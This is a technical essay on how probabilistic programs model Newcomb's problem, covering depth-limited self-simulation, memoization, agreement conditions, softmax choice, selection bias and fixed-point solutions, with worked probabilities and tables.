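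Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, reach the same conclusion about distribution caching. An interpreter can compute and cache the distribution of each distinct call if no call can lead to another call with the same arguments. If one can, which they term self-recursion, direct caching is "no longer feasible" because it could go on forever.

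Stuhlmüller and Goodman add that self-recursion is common. It occurs in guess-and-check, where a function that fails its check calls itself again with the same arguments. A sampler can handle this as long as each attempt has some chance of success. A program that tries to compute the exact distribution gets stuck, because it needs the distribution of the retry, which is the same distribution it is computing. With `choose()` the sampler gets stuck too, because every run makes the self-call. Their algorithm treats the result of a repeated call as an unknown in a system of equations and solves the system.

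Direct caching works if the arguments change with each recursive call. The package webppl-dp, which provides a form of `cache` for functions that call each other, includes an example with two functions, `even` and `odd`. Each answers directly for zero and otherwise calls the other with a number one lower. Evaluating `odd(3)` takes four calls. Evaluating `odd(5)` afterwards takes only two more, because `even(4)` uses the stored result for `odd(3)`. A depth limit gives `choose()` an argument that decreases in the same way.

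### Caching with a depth limit

Without a cache, enumeration repeats the whole inner inference for each candidate action, for a total of 2,047 evaluations at depth 10. Caching `choice_distribution` reduces this to 11, one for each depth from 10 down to 0, because at every level the second candidate uses the distribution stored for the first. The probability of one-boxing is still 1/(1 + exp(alpha)), because both candidates face a prediction from the same distribution as before.

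Sampling without a cache takes far more computation. At alpha 1, guess-and-check almost never keeps a run with an empty box. From depth 2 on, an attempt therefore succeeds only if the inner call returns one-boxing, which has probability 0.269, and the run is then kept with probability 0.684 on average. Each call therefore takes an average of 5.44 attempts. At depth 1 the inner call is a fair coin, so the average is 2.92. Since each attempt makes a new call one level down, `choose(10)` makes an average of 2.92 × 5.44⁹, or about 12 million, coin tosses at the bottom.

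Stuhlmüller and Goodman found the same pattern in a model of a speaker and a listener who reason about each other. As the nested reasoning got deeper, the running time of their algorithm grew linearly. The expected running time grew exponentially for both guess-and-check and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves from one run to another by small random changes.

Their algorithm saves some computation by sharing work between agents. They apply it to a puzzle about islanders who don't know their own eye colour and must leave once they work it out. Every islander reasons about what all the others concluded the day before, which depends on the day before that. But on any given day all the blue-eyed islanders do the same calculation, so the algorithm does it only once. An agent and a predictor that both need the distribution of `choose(9)` can share the work in the same way. They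 still draw from it separately, so their results can differ.

Newer tools build this kind of saving into the language. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a language for programs in which agents think about each other. Its name stands for several phrases, including "memoized matrix operations". The language turns exact enumeration into array operations that graphics processors can run in parallel, and its developers report speedups of 3,000 times or more. The method needs every random choice to have finitely many possible values, as is the case in Newcomb's problem.

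In memo, a programmer represents an agent's action with a `chooses` statement and the agent's model of somebody else with a `thinks` statement, which can be nested. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues explain in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) that memo treats two agents' choices as separate random variables and keeps an agent's belief about a choice separate from the choice itself. A direct translation of the depth-limited `choose()` into memo should therefore two-box as well.

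### An infallible predictor and an agent that still takes both boxes

With independent draws, the predictor is sometimes wrong. A programmer can prevent this by memoizing the agent's final choice in the outer program, which plays the part of the real world:

```
final_choice = mem(choose)

prediction = final_choice(10)
action     = final_choice(10)
```

Nothing changes inside `choose`. While deliberating, the agent still calls the unmemoized `choose(9)` and draws its candidate action and the prediction separately.

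The prediction and the action are now the same stored value, so the predictor is always right. At alpha 5 the agent still one-boxes with probability 0.0067, because the value is shared only after the agent has deliberated. Its average payoff is still 7.7, because the box is full and the agent takes the extra 1 as often as before, and the payoff is the sum of the box's contents and any extra 1 taken.

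Sharing the draw does change how the payoffs correlate with the actions. With independent draws, one-boxing averaged 6.7 and two-boxing 7.7, but with the shared draw, one-boxing always pays 1000 and two-boxing always pays 1. An evidential decision theorist who read the outer program would recommend one-boxing. The agent weights the runs inside its deliberation by payoff, so it would reflect any correlation among them, but those runs don't contain this correlation.

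### Why memoizing every call doesn't help

Perhaps the correlation would get into the deliberation if the programmer memoized all the calls, including the inner ones:

```
choose = mem(the depth-limited choice function)

prediction = choose(9)
action     = choose(10)
```

`mem` keeps one value per argument, so the program makes a separate draw for each depth, including 9 and 10. The depth argument that stops the recursion therefore also prevents the predictor and the agent from sharing a draw. At alpha 5, prediction and action match 98.7% of the time, as they would without memoization.

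When the agent deliberates at depth 10, it calls `choose(9)`. Under Church's definition, this call returns the stored value that has already determined whether the real box is full, so the agent in effect sees inside the opaque box before it chooses. It still two-boxes with the same probability, because taking both boxes pays 1 more whether or not the opaque box is full.

### Sharing the candidate action

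To get the match into the deliberation, the programmer has to share the candidate action, before the agent has settled on anything:

```
choose():
    candidate  = mem(a fair draw between one-box and two-box)
    action     = candidate()
    prediction = candidate()
    million    = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    payoff     = million + thousand
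    weight this run by exp(alpha × payoff)
    return action
```

The prediction line no longer starts an inference, so the program ends without a depth limit. Before weighting, the four combinations of action and prediction have these probabilities:

| Action | Prediction | Payoff | Two separate fair draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 1000 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| one-box | two-box | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
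| two-box | one-box | 1001 | 1/4 | 0 |
| two-box | two-box | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Only the two matching combinations remain. One-boxing has weight 1/2 × exp(1000 × alpha) and two-boxing has weight 1/2 × exp(alpha), so the odds of one-boxing are exp(999 × alpha). At an alpha of 0.005, the agent one-boxes 99.3% of the time, whereas the agent with independent draws two-boxes that often at an alpha of 5. Weighting by expected utility gives the same odds because each action leads to a single payoff.

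The programmer can combine either kind of deliberation with either kind of outer program. At alpha 5, the results are:

| Draws in the deliberation | Draws in the outer program | Chance of one-boxing | Chance that prediction and action match | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | independent | 0.0067 | 0.987 | 7.7 |
| independent | shared | 0.0067 | 1 | 7.7 |
| shared | independent | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1000 |
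| shared | shared | almost 1 | 1 | 1000 |

The average payoff depends only on how the agent deliberates. An agent that shares the candidate does well even if the predictor actually makes a separate draw, because both draws come from a distribution in which two-boxing almost never occurs.

### The agent's random bits

A predictor with a complete copy of the agent's code can still be wrong about an agent that randomizes. If it runs the code with its own random numbers, it is right with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the agent's chance of one-boxing. If it instead computes q and always predicts the more likely action, it does better and is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). For the two-boxing agent at alpha 1, the first method is right 60.7% of the time and the second 73.1%.

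No method predicts better than the second if the agent's random numbers are independent of everything the predictor can access. A perfect predictor therefore needs either an agent that doesn't randomize or access to the random bits the agent will use. Memoizing the final choice has the same effect as giving the predictor those bits, because the predictor's call and the agent's call then return the result of the same draw.

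This requirement is easy to meet on an ordinary computer. A program usually gets its random numbers from a generator that computes them from a starting number, the seed. Two copies of the agent with the same seed make the same choice if they also start at the same point in the sequence and use the numbers in the same order.

Sharing random bits can make the prediction match the action where memoizing every call failed to. Suppose `choose(9)` and `choose(10)` each compute their distribution by enumeration, then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and return one-boxing if it is below q. Both depths have the same q, so they return the same action if they get the same random number, even though `mem` would treat them as different calls. The predictor is then perfect, but the agent still takes both boxes if its deliberation draws the prediction independently of the candidate.

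### Can the match hold for every candidate?

A two-boxer will object to the program that shares the candidate action because it makes a settled fact, whether the box is full, depend on the action the agent is considering. The program fills the box in runs where the agent considers one-boxing and leaves it empty in runs where the agent considers two-boxing.

Programmers can make a similar mistake. Chandra and colleagues describe Zoe, who wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will visit. Suppose Ali is equally likely to be at any of ten bars, so Zoe has a 10% chance of meeting him wherever she goes. In a tempting but incorrect WebPPL program, Ali picks a bar, Zoe picks a bar, and `factor` adds 10 to the log-weight of every run in which they meet. The program then puts the probability of a meeting at exp(10)/(exp(10) + 9), or 99.96%.

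Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, in *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, discuss the reverse case, in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali and a similar program finds that they never meet. They say Zoe has "mind control" over Ali, because the inference picks his bar as well as hers. The developers of memo call this kind of bug perpetration confusion, meaning confusion over which agent controls which random choice. The memo compiler rejects a program in which an agent's choice depends on something the agent doesn't know, so Zoe has to average over the bars where Ali might be, much as a causal decision theorist averages over the contents of the box with fixed probabilities.

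One-boxers can reply that Ali has no reason to be wherever Zoe goes, whereas in Newcomb's problem the prediction matches the choice by stipulation. If the predictor is perfect, nobody ever one-boxes and finds an empty box, so the agent shouldn't include such runs when it deliberates. At alpha 5, an agent that deliberates with independent draws gives the box a 0.67% chance of being full if it one-boxes, but the true figure is 100% when the outer program shares the draw.

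(Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum also point out that dropping memo's rule would give a language that allows mind-reading, which could model how people think about omniscient beings. A perfect predictor is close to being one.)

The stipulation doesn't settle the matter, because the program that memoizes only the final choice satisfies it too. In that program, every prediction is correct, but the agent still takes both boxes. One-boxers need the prediction to match every action the agent considers, not only the one it takes. Causal decision theorists deny that it does. If an agent who is about to two-box took one box instead, they would say, that box would still be empty and the predictor would be wrong. One-boxers can answer that when the prediction comes from the agent's own code and random bits, it couldn't have differed from the action.

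## Conditioning on a correct prediction

A programmer can make the prediction match every action the agent considers by having the program draw a prediction and an action separately, then discard every run in which they differ. With this agreement condition, the agent usually takes one box. How strongly it favors one box, and whether it does at all, depends on where the prediction comes from and how the payoffs enter the program.

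### A predictor made of one line

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, write Newcomb's problem in this way. Their language is small enough to work through with pen and paper. It has random draws and an `observe` statement, which discards the runs that don't meet a condition. In their version the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing:

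```
prediction = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
choice     = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
observe prediction = choice
outcome    = the payoff for this prediction and choice
observe choice = one-box
return outcome
```

After the first two lines, there are four combinations of prediction and choice, each with probability 1/4. The third line removes the two mismatches, so the $0 and $11 outcomes cannot occur. One-boxing with $10 and two-boxing with $1 remain, each still with probability 1/4. The fifth line removes the two-boxing run, and rescaling the remaining run to probability 1 gives $10 for certain. To evaluate the other action, the programmer changes the fifth line to `observe choice = two-box`, and the program returns $1 for certain.

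The prediction in this program is a coin toss. The predictor is accurate only because the third line removes the tosses that came out wrong. The program never calls the agent, so there is no simulation to cause a regress.

The program only computes the value of each choice, and someone outside it has to compare them. Di Lavore and Román's Haskell code for an earlier version of the method makes this step explicit and so implements evidential decision theory. One function takes an action, conditions on the agent having performed it, and returns the payoff. A separate maximizer then picks the action with the highest payoff, which is one-boxing.

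With fair draws, conditioning on agreement between the action and the prediction gives the same distribution as the program that uses one shared draw for both. With unfair draws the two programs differ, because conditioning lets the prediction's probabilities affect the action. Suppose every draw gives one-boxing with probability 0.3. A single shared draw leaves the probability of one-boxing at 0.3. Two separate draws agree on one-boxing with probability 0.09 and on two-boxing with probability 0.49, so conditioning on agreement lowers the probability of one-boxing to about 0.155.

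### A predictor that is right 80% of the time

For an imperfect predictor, Di Lavore and colleagues add a variable called `correctness`. It comes out true with probability 4/5 if prediction and choice match and 1/5 if they don't, and the program observes that it is true. Mismatched runs therefore survive, but with a quarter of the weight of matching ones:

| Prediction | Choice | Outcome | Weight |
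|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | $10 | 1/5 |
| two-box | one-box | $0 | 1/20 |
| one-box | two-box | $11 | 1/20 |
| two-box | two-box | $1 | 1/5 |

Given one-boxing, the outcome is $10 with probability 4/5 and nothing with probability 1/5, an average of $8. Given two-boxing, it is $11 with probability 1/5 and $1 with probability 4/5, an average of $3. One-boxing is still better, but by $5 instead of $9. With these payoffs, the averages are equal when the predictor is 55% accurate.

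The 80% weight on a match equals the predictor's accuracy for each action only because the prediction is first drawn with a fair coin toss. If the first line drew one-boxing 1% of the time, then with the same `correctness` variable the predictor would be right about only 3.9% of one-boxers. The average payoffs would be about $0.39 for one-boxing and $1.03 for two-boxing, so an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes.

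### Putting the self-call back

The depth-limited choice function can use an agreement condition too. The only new line is the one that discards mismatches, and payoffs are again in units of $1,000:

```
choose(depth):
    if depth is 0: return one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    action     = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    prediction = choose(depth − 1)
    keep this run only if prediction is action
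    million    = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    payoff     = million + thousand
    weight this run by exp(alpha × payoff)
    return action
```

Sennesh's agents cooperated by means of a similar condition. Let p again be the probability that `choose(depth − 1)` returns one-boxing. A one-boxing run survives only if the prediction was one-boxing, and a two-boxing run only if it was two-boxing:

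```
one-boxing:  1/2 × p × exp(1000 × alpha)
two-boxing:  1/2 × (1 − p) × exp(alpha)
```

With independent draws and no condition, p cancelled. Now it doesn't, because p appears in one line and 1 − p in the other. Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds of one-boxing:

```
new odds = p / (1 − p) × exp(999 × alpha)
```

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds one level down, so each level multiplies the odds by exp(999 × alpha). When alpha is 0.001, this factor is about 2.72. The coin toss at depth 0 has odds of 1, and the chance of one-boxing rises with depth:

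| Depth | Odds of one-boxing | Chance of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

At depth k the odds are exp(999 × alpha × k), the same as if the agent had reasoned once with alpha k times as large. At the higher values of alpha used earlier, one level is enough. When alpha is 1, each level multiplies the odds by exp(999).

The base case also matters now. If the agent at depth 0 one-boxes only 1% of the time, its odds are 1/99, and with alpha at 0.001 the agent doesn't one-box more than half the time until depth 5. If it never one-boxes at depth 0, the odds are zero and stay zero at every depth. The prediction acts on the agent like Sally's habit of pressing one button. If the predictor rarely forecasts an action, the agreement condition rejects most runs with that action before the payoffs have any effect.

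This looks like the wrong way round, since the predictor is supposed to follow the agent. A programmer can avoid it by moving the condition into a smaller inference for each candidate action. That inference runs the predictor, keeps only the runs where the prediction matches the action, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and averages the payoff. Discarded runs no longer count against an action, because the rescaling is done separately for each action. The average is 1000 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, whatever p is, as long as both predictions are possible. The outer inference then weights each action by exp(alpha × its average), so the odds of one-boxing are exp(999 × alpha) at every depth. With alpha at 0.001, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.73. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) defines the evidential rule this way,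 as choosing the action with the highest average utility after rescaling.

Neither program makes the real predictor infallible, because the condition applies only while the agent deliberates. In the first version at depth 3, every run in the agent's deliberation has a correct prediction, but if the outer program fills the box using an independent call to `choose(2)`, the real prediction is right about 84% of the time.

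### How lucky runs reverse the answer

With a perfect predictor, each action has only one possible payoff, so the action's expected utility is just the utility of that payoff. If the predictor is right only 80% of the time, each action has two possible payoffs, and it matters whether the program weights an action by its expected utility or weights each run by its own utility.

With the $10 and $1 boxes, and utility measured in dollars, weighting by expected utility gives odds of exp(5 × alpha) in favour of one-boxing, because the averages are 8 and 3. Weighting each run gives the two actions these weights, apart from a common factor:

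```
one-boxing:  0.8 × exp(10 × alpha) + 0.2
two-boxing:  0.2 × exp(11 × alpha) + 0.8 × exp(alpha)
```

| Alpha | Chance of one-boxing, weighting by expected utility | Chance of one-boxing, weighting each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.60 |
| 1.39 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 2 | almost 1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.03 |

At low alpha the two methods nearly agree. As alpha grows, the first agent becomes more likely to take one box, while the second reverses its trend toward one-boxing and ends up taking both boxes.

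The exponential gives more weight to higher payoffs, and the highest is the $11 that a two-boxer gets when the predictor is wrong. Once alpha is large enough for the runs with an empty box to be negligible, only the $10 runs from one-boxing and the $11 runs from two-boxing matter. The $10 run is four times as probable given one-boxing as the $11 run is given two-boxing, but the $11 run has exp(alpha) times as much weight because it pays $1 more. Two-boxing therefore wins when exp(alpha) exceeds 4, or when alpha exceeds ln 4, about 1.39.

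This is the same effect that made Sally press the wrong button one time in ten. The agent overvalues unlikely payoffs. With alpha at 2, it treats a 4/5 chance of $10 as equal to a certain $9.89, and it treats two-boxing, with its 1/5 chance of $11, as equal to a certain $10.20.

A bigger prize doesn't prevent the reversal, since the $10 is part of both winning outcomes and cancels. The reversal depends on the predictor's accuracy and the value of the visible box. In the original problem, with a 99% predictor and payoffs in units of $1,000, the agent that weights each run starts to favor two-boxing when alpha passes the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. At an alpha of 5, it one-boxes only 40% of the time, even though one-boxing has the higher expected utility by 979.

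When the agent that weights each run takes both boxes, its reason differs from a causal decision theorist's. A causal decision theorist prefers both boxes however little the extra dollar influences the choice and however accurate the predictor is. The weighting agent prefers one box at low alpha. If the predictor is perfect, it prefers one box at every alpha, because there are no runs in which it takes both boxes and the opaque box is full.

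### Two ways to split one distribution

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to a choice that a programmer also has to make. They describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist. Both start from the joint distribution of choice and prediction, which gives a probability to each of the four combinations, but they factorize it differently:

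```
Fearful:  P(prediction given choice) × P(choice)
Realist:  P(choice given prediction) × P(prediction)
```

Fearful assumes that the predictor controls P(prediction given choice), its accuracy, and that the agent controls P(choice). With a perfect predictor, the agent does best by one-boxing with certainty, for a payoff of $1,000,000. Realist assumes that the predictor controls P(prediction) and that the agent controls P(choice given prediction). Because the agent can't see the prediction, it has to use the same probabilities for both predictions. Two-boxing with certainty is then best, whatever the prediction was.

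Any joint distribution can be factorized in both orders, so the order alone can't explain the conflict. The conflict comes from what each reasoner allows the two players to set freely. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of freedoms are incompatible. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r about each action, where r is more than one half, and let z be the agent's chance of two-boxing. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

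| | Two-boxing | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts two-boxing | r × z | (1 − r) × (1 − z) |
| Predicts one-boxing | (1 − r) × z | r × (1 − z) |

For Realist, the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing must be the same in both rows. If z is neither 0 nor 1, setting the ratios equal gives r² = (1 − r)², so r must be one half. Therefore, if the predictor is better than chance about both actions, Realist cannot randomize and must be certain to take one box or certain to take two. Wolpert and Benford note that certain one-boxing is more profitable.

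The proof explains a result from the depth-limited program with independent draws. The predictor in that program correctly predicted 99.3% of two-boxers and 0.7% of one-boxers. Whenever choice and prediction are independent, these two figures must add up to 100%, because they are the probabilities of predicting two-boxing and one-boxing.

Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), checks whether some mixture of the two games would work. Giving the agent the freedom it has in Fearful's game and the predictor the freedom it has in Realist's produces Realist's game again. The other mixtures are "over-played", meaning the players can make choices that no single joint distribution satisfies.

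Fearful's program draws the choice and then sets the prediction to match it with probability r. The shared draw is the special case where r is 1. Realist's program is the depth-limited `choose()` without an agreement condition. The program with the `observe` line makes two separate draws, as Realist's does, but produces Fearful's distribution because the condition removes or reduces the mismatches.

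When the self-call program also requires the action and the prediction to agree, this condition can override the players' own probabilities. With alpha at 0.001, the agent at depth 2 draws its action from a fair coin, while its predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.73. The two draws can't always match while keeping these probabilities, so the condition changes one of them. Before the payoffs are taken into account, the agent's probability of one-boxing in the surviving runs rises from 0.5 to 0.73, matching the prediction.

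*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalizes the problem with the contents of the box drawn first, as in the story, but this order alone does not give Realist's answer. The box is full or empty with equal probability, and the agent then takes the matching action with probability 1 − epsilon, where epsilon is a small error rate. By Bayes' rule, the box is full with probability 1 − epsilon given one-boxing, so an evidential theorist takes one box. With this factorization, the program gives Realist's answer only if the action does not depend on the contents of the box.

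Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is ambiguous, and that it has one correct answer as soon as somebody specifies the game. They say that this needs only probability theory and expected utility, without any notion of causation or free will. Causal theorists have good reason to resist the last part. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives both recommendations from one model, in which the prediction correlates with the action but stays the same whatever anyone makes the agent do. Let x be the value of the visible box and m the value of the opaque box when full. Holding the prediction fixed, two-boxing is better by x. Conditioning on the action instead, one-boxing is better if

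```
P(predicts two-boxing given two-boxing)
  − P(predicts two-boxing given one-boxing)  >  x / m
```

With the 80% predictor and the $10 and $1 boxes, the left side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.1. Both answers come from the same joint distribution, so the remaining disagreement is about which quantity to compute from it.

Wolpert and Benford point out that their analysis doesn't depend on whether the prediction comes before or after the choice. They even allow the "predictor" to watch the agent choose. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, agrees that the prediction could come afterwards, but only if the agent has no effect on it. For Lewis, the problem would be different if the predictor watched the choice. The joint distribution would be the same whether or not the agent affected the prediction, so a program that specifies only the joint distribution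 leaves out Lewis's requirement.

### Does the match depend on the choice?

The causal theorist objects that the agreement condition treats a correlation as something the action controls. In the program of Di Lavore and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. Suppose 1,000 people face such a predictor, and half of them take one box. The predictor predicts correctly for about 500 of them. Among those 500, every one-boxer has $10 and every two-boxer has $1. These records alone show exactly the correlation that the program computes. But each of these one-boxers would have had $11 by taking both boxes, and the prediction about them would have been wrong.

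Statisticians call this selection bias. A variable with two or more causes is a collider, and keeping only the cases where it has a certain value can make its causes correlate even if they are independent. *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023) illustrates this with Death in Damascus, a standard case in decision theory. A traveller and Death each decide whether to go to Damascus or Aleppo, and the traveller dies if they meet. Among travellers who survive, Death was always in the other city. It doesn't follow that if a survivor had gone to the other city, Death would have switched too. Such correlations don't normally support claims about what would have happened otherwise.

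Like the meeting between Zoe and Ali, a match between prediction and action is a collider. To evaluate the actions causally in Di Lavore and colleagues' program, a programmer would condition on a match, hold the resulting distribution of the prediction fixed, and then set the action by hand without checking for a match again. In that distribution, the prediction is one-boxing half the time, so one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing $6.

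Di Lavore and Román include the smoking lesion problem, which causal theorists often use against evidential decision theory. In it, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −1,000, so smoking is better by 1 whether or not the agent gets cancer. Conditioning makes smoking evidence of the gene and so favors not smoking. Di Lavore and Román accept that causal decision theory does better here, and they stress that the verdict assumes a correlation between the desire and the act. An evidential theorist can question that assumption, since an agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke may learn nothing more about her genes from her decision.

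The evidential reply is that, in Newcomb's problem, the match between prediction and choice doesn't come from selecting records. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) gives a version of Death in Damascus in which Fate guarantees that the traveller and Death will meet, so the collider is constrained to a single value. If the traveller had gone to the other city, Death would have been there instead, so the traveller in effect controls Death's movements. The paper credits this point to Price and Weslake and leaves open whether such control counts as causation. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) adds that this sort of constraint can come in degrees, so a one-boxer can also read the weights for an 80% predictor this way.

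The same `observe` line encodes both a selected match and a guaranteed one, and the probabilities are the same in both cases. Whether the condition justifies one-boxing depends on whether the predictor would still have been right if the agent had chosen differently, which the line doesn't express. The reply from constrained colliders is sound for Fate, but a causal theorist can deny that any such guarantee exists for an ordinary predictor, which forecasts the choice and then leaves.

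The guarantee can also determine the agent's action by itself. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million. An agreement condition then removes every run in which the agent takes both boxes, so the inference returns one-boxing without comparing the two actions. If the agent sees an empty box, the same condition forces it to take both. Di Lavore and Román report that evidential decision theory still prescribes one-boxing in the transparent version. They get this result by comparing the actions before the agent has seen a particular prediction, which an agent looking at a full box can no longer do.

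One-boxers have another reply, which doesn't depend on control. As the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal theorists have to say that a rational agent sometimes picks an undesirable act over a more desirable one. With the 80% predictor, an agent that learns it has taken both boxes should expect $3, and one that learns it has taken only the opaque box should expect $8. Causal theorists still recommend taking both boxes, the act the agent would be sorrier to learn it had performed. They accept this because they don't count good news as a reason to act.

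The `observe` line also doesn't specify how the predictor comes to be right. In the same paper, Di Lavore and colleagues use the Monty Hall problem to show why that can matter. A car is behind one of three doors, the player picks the middle one, and the host opens the left one, revealing no car. If the host knew where the car was and avoided it, the right door has the car with probability 2/3. If the host opened the left door by accident, the probability is 1/2. The player sees the same thing in both cases, but the probability depends on how the host came to open that door.

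The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that none of the real-life cases proposed so far is an actual Newcomb problem. He challenges those who think the problem forces a rethinking of evidential decision theory to describe a real-life case fully and to explain how a rational agent could have the conditional probabilities it requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with scenarios that specify how a predictor could be significantly accurate and what the participant should believe about it. The self-call provides part of such a description by specifying how the predictor makes its forecast. But in `choose()`, one line produces the forecast and another requires it to match the agent's choice. Deleting the second line leaves the predictor's method unchanged, but the agent goes back to taking both boxes.

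## Fixed points: solving for a choice that predicts itself

A depth limit makes `choose()` finish by having the predictor run a slightly different agent. A programmer can instead leave the self-call as it is and treat its result as an unknown in an equation. Let p be the probability that `choose()` returns one-boxing. The predictor calls the same function, so it also forecasts one-boxing with probability p. The other lines of the program then determine how likely the agent is to take one box, given such a forecast. Call that probability F(p). Both numbers describe the same function, so they have to be equal:

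```
p = F(p)
```

Mathematicians call a solution a fixed point of F. Each level of the depth-limited programs applies F to the probability from the level below, so `choose(3)` applies F three times, starting from the base case. If the probability reaches a fixed point, adding more levels doesn't change it.

### From a program to a system of equations

Stuhlmüller and Goodman's algorithm for self-recursive programs derives such equations from the code and solves them. It works, for example, on a program that stops at random, where enumeration never finishes. Here is one with an agreement condition and a stopping probability of 0.1:

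```
choose():
    action     = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    prediction = a fair coin toss if flip(0.1), otherwise choose()
    keep this run only if prediction is action
    weight this run by exp(alpha × payoff)
    return action
```

The algorithm runs the program but interrupts it at every random choice and every function call. At a random choice, it adds a node to a graph, with one branch for each outcome, and follows every branch. At a function call, it checks whether the same call has come up before. It gives a new call its own part of the graph. If the call is a repeat, like the self-call here, the algorithm adds only a reference to the existing part, and the branch that made the call waits.

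Meanwhile, the branch with the coin toss runs to the end, which shows that `choose()` can return either one-boxing or two-boxing. The algorithm then resumes the waiting branch once for each value and multiplies the branch's probability by the still unknown probability of that value. Conditioning needs no special treatment, because a failed attempt in guess-and-check is one more repeated call.

The finished graph is a factored sum-product network. It has sums for alternatives, products for things that happen together, markers for returned values, and references to other nodes. The references can form loops, so nobody can evaluate the graph from the bottom up, but it can be read as a system of equations. For this program the system simplifies to two:

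```
r = 0.05 + 0.9 × p
p = K × r / (K × r + 1 − r)        where K = exp(999 × alpha)
```

Here r is the probability that the prediction is one-boxing.

The algorithm next groups equations that depend on each other, directly or through other equations. These groups are the strongly connected components of the graph, and p and r form one of them. The algorithm solves each group after the groups it depends on. Within a group, it substitutes where it can and otherwise uses Newton's method or fixed-point iteration. Fixed-point iteration starts with a guess for p, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. With alpha at 0.001 and a first guess of 0.5, the next guesses are 0.73, 0.87 and 0.93, and they eventually settle at 0.970.

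Stuhlmüller and Goodman define the value of a network only "if a unique solution exists". They also allow only sums and products, which rules out an agent that weights actions by expected utility, because p then appears inside an exponential. (They mention softmax choice as something that exact inference makes easier to add.)

The original `choose()`, by contrast, has no coin toss. Its only branch can't continue until `choose()` itself returns a value, and nothing else in the program can supply one. The algorithm therefore stops with nothing left to process, leaving a network in which `choose()` returns neither action.

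### Why the endless program has no result

The empty network agrees with the usual meaning of a recursive program, which theorists define by running the program for a limited number of steps, recording the probability of each result so far, and raising the step limit. *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"* (Zhang and Amin, 2022) analyzes guess-and-check written as a function that calls itself after each failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the probability u that the function returns satisfies u = 0.2 + 0.8 × u. Starting from u = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on, and these values approach 1.

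A function that only calls itself gives the equation u = u. Every number solves this equation, but iterating from zero always gives zero. In general, iterating from zero finds the least solution, which assigns each result only the probability that the program's steps produce.

The endless `choose()` is like the function that only calls itself. Let a be the probability that it returns one-boxing and b the probability that it returns two-boxing, where a + b may be less than 1. Then a = b = 0 is the smallest possible solution, and it is consistent because a call that waits for another call that never returns will never return either. The equation p = F(p) leaves out this solution because it relies on the assumption that `choose()` returns an action.

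Nested inference makes the definition harder to state because an inner inference must divide its weights by their total, which depends on runs that may contain further inferences or never end. Zhang and Amin handle this by giving the outer program and all its inner inferences a single shared step budget. They prove that as the budget grows, the probability of returning a value never falls and the total never rises, so both have limits. They checked the main parts of their theory with the proof assistant Coq.

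Under their definition the endless `choose()` returns each action with probability 0, whatever the budget. The total stays at 1, because no run reaches the line that would reduce its weight, and all of it belongs to runs that never end. (Their language allows only weights up to 1, so the programmer would have to subtract 1001 from the payoff before taking the exponential. This rescales every run equally.)

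Solving p = F(p) therefore gives the program a new meaning. A solution is a probability that `choose()` could consistently return if it returned anything, but running the code would not produce it. Anyone who uses the equation has to say whether a solution exists and, if there are several, which one to use.

### One solution, two solutions or none

With independent draws, the prediction has no effect on the choice, so F(p) is 1/(1 + exp(alpha)) for every p, and the agent takes both boxes. Because F is constant, it has exactly one fixed point, and iteration reaches it in one step from any starting value.

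With an agreement condition in every run and no random stopping, the function is

```
F(p) = K × p / (K × p + 1 − p)
```

with K as before. Both 0 and 1 are fixed points, because the condition discards every run with an action that the predictor never forecasts. When alpha is positive, the two solutions behave differently under iteration. A small p grows by a factor of nearly K at each step, while a p close to 1 moves closer still. So 1 attracts and 0 repels, and only a base case that never one-boxes stays at 0. When alpha is zero, F(p) = p, and every probability is a solution.

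Stuhlmüller and Goodman's definition gives this program no value, because the solution isn't unique. The program above had only one solution because its predictor used a fair coin to make its forecast whenever it randomly stopped, which removed the solution at 0. If the predictor instead forecast two-boxing whenever it stopped, with the same stopping probability and alpha, 0 would be a solution again, along with 0.935.

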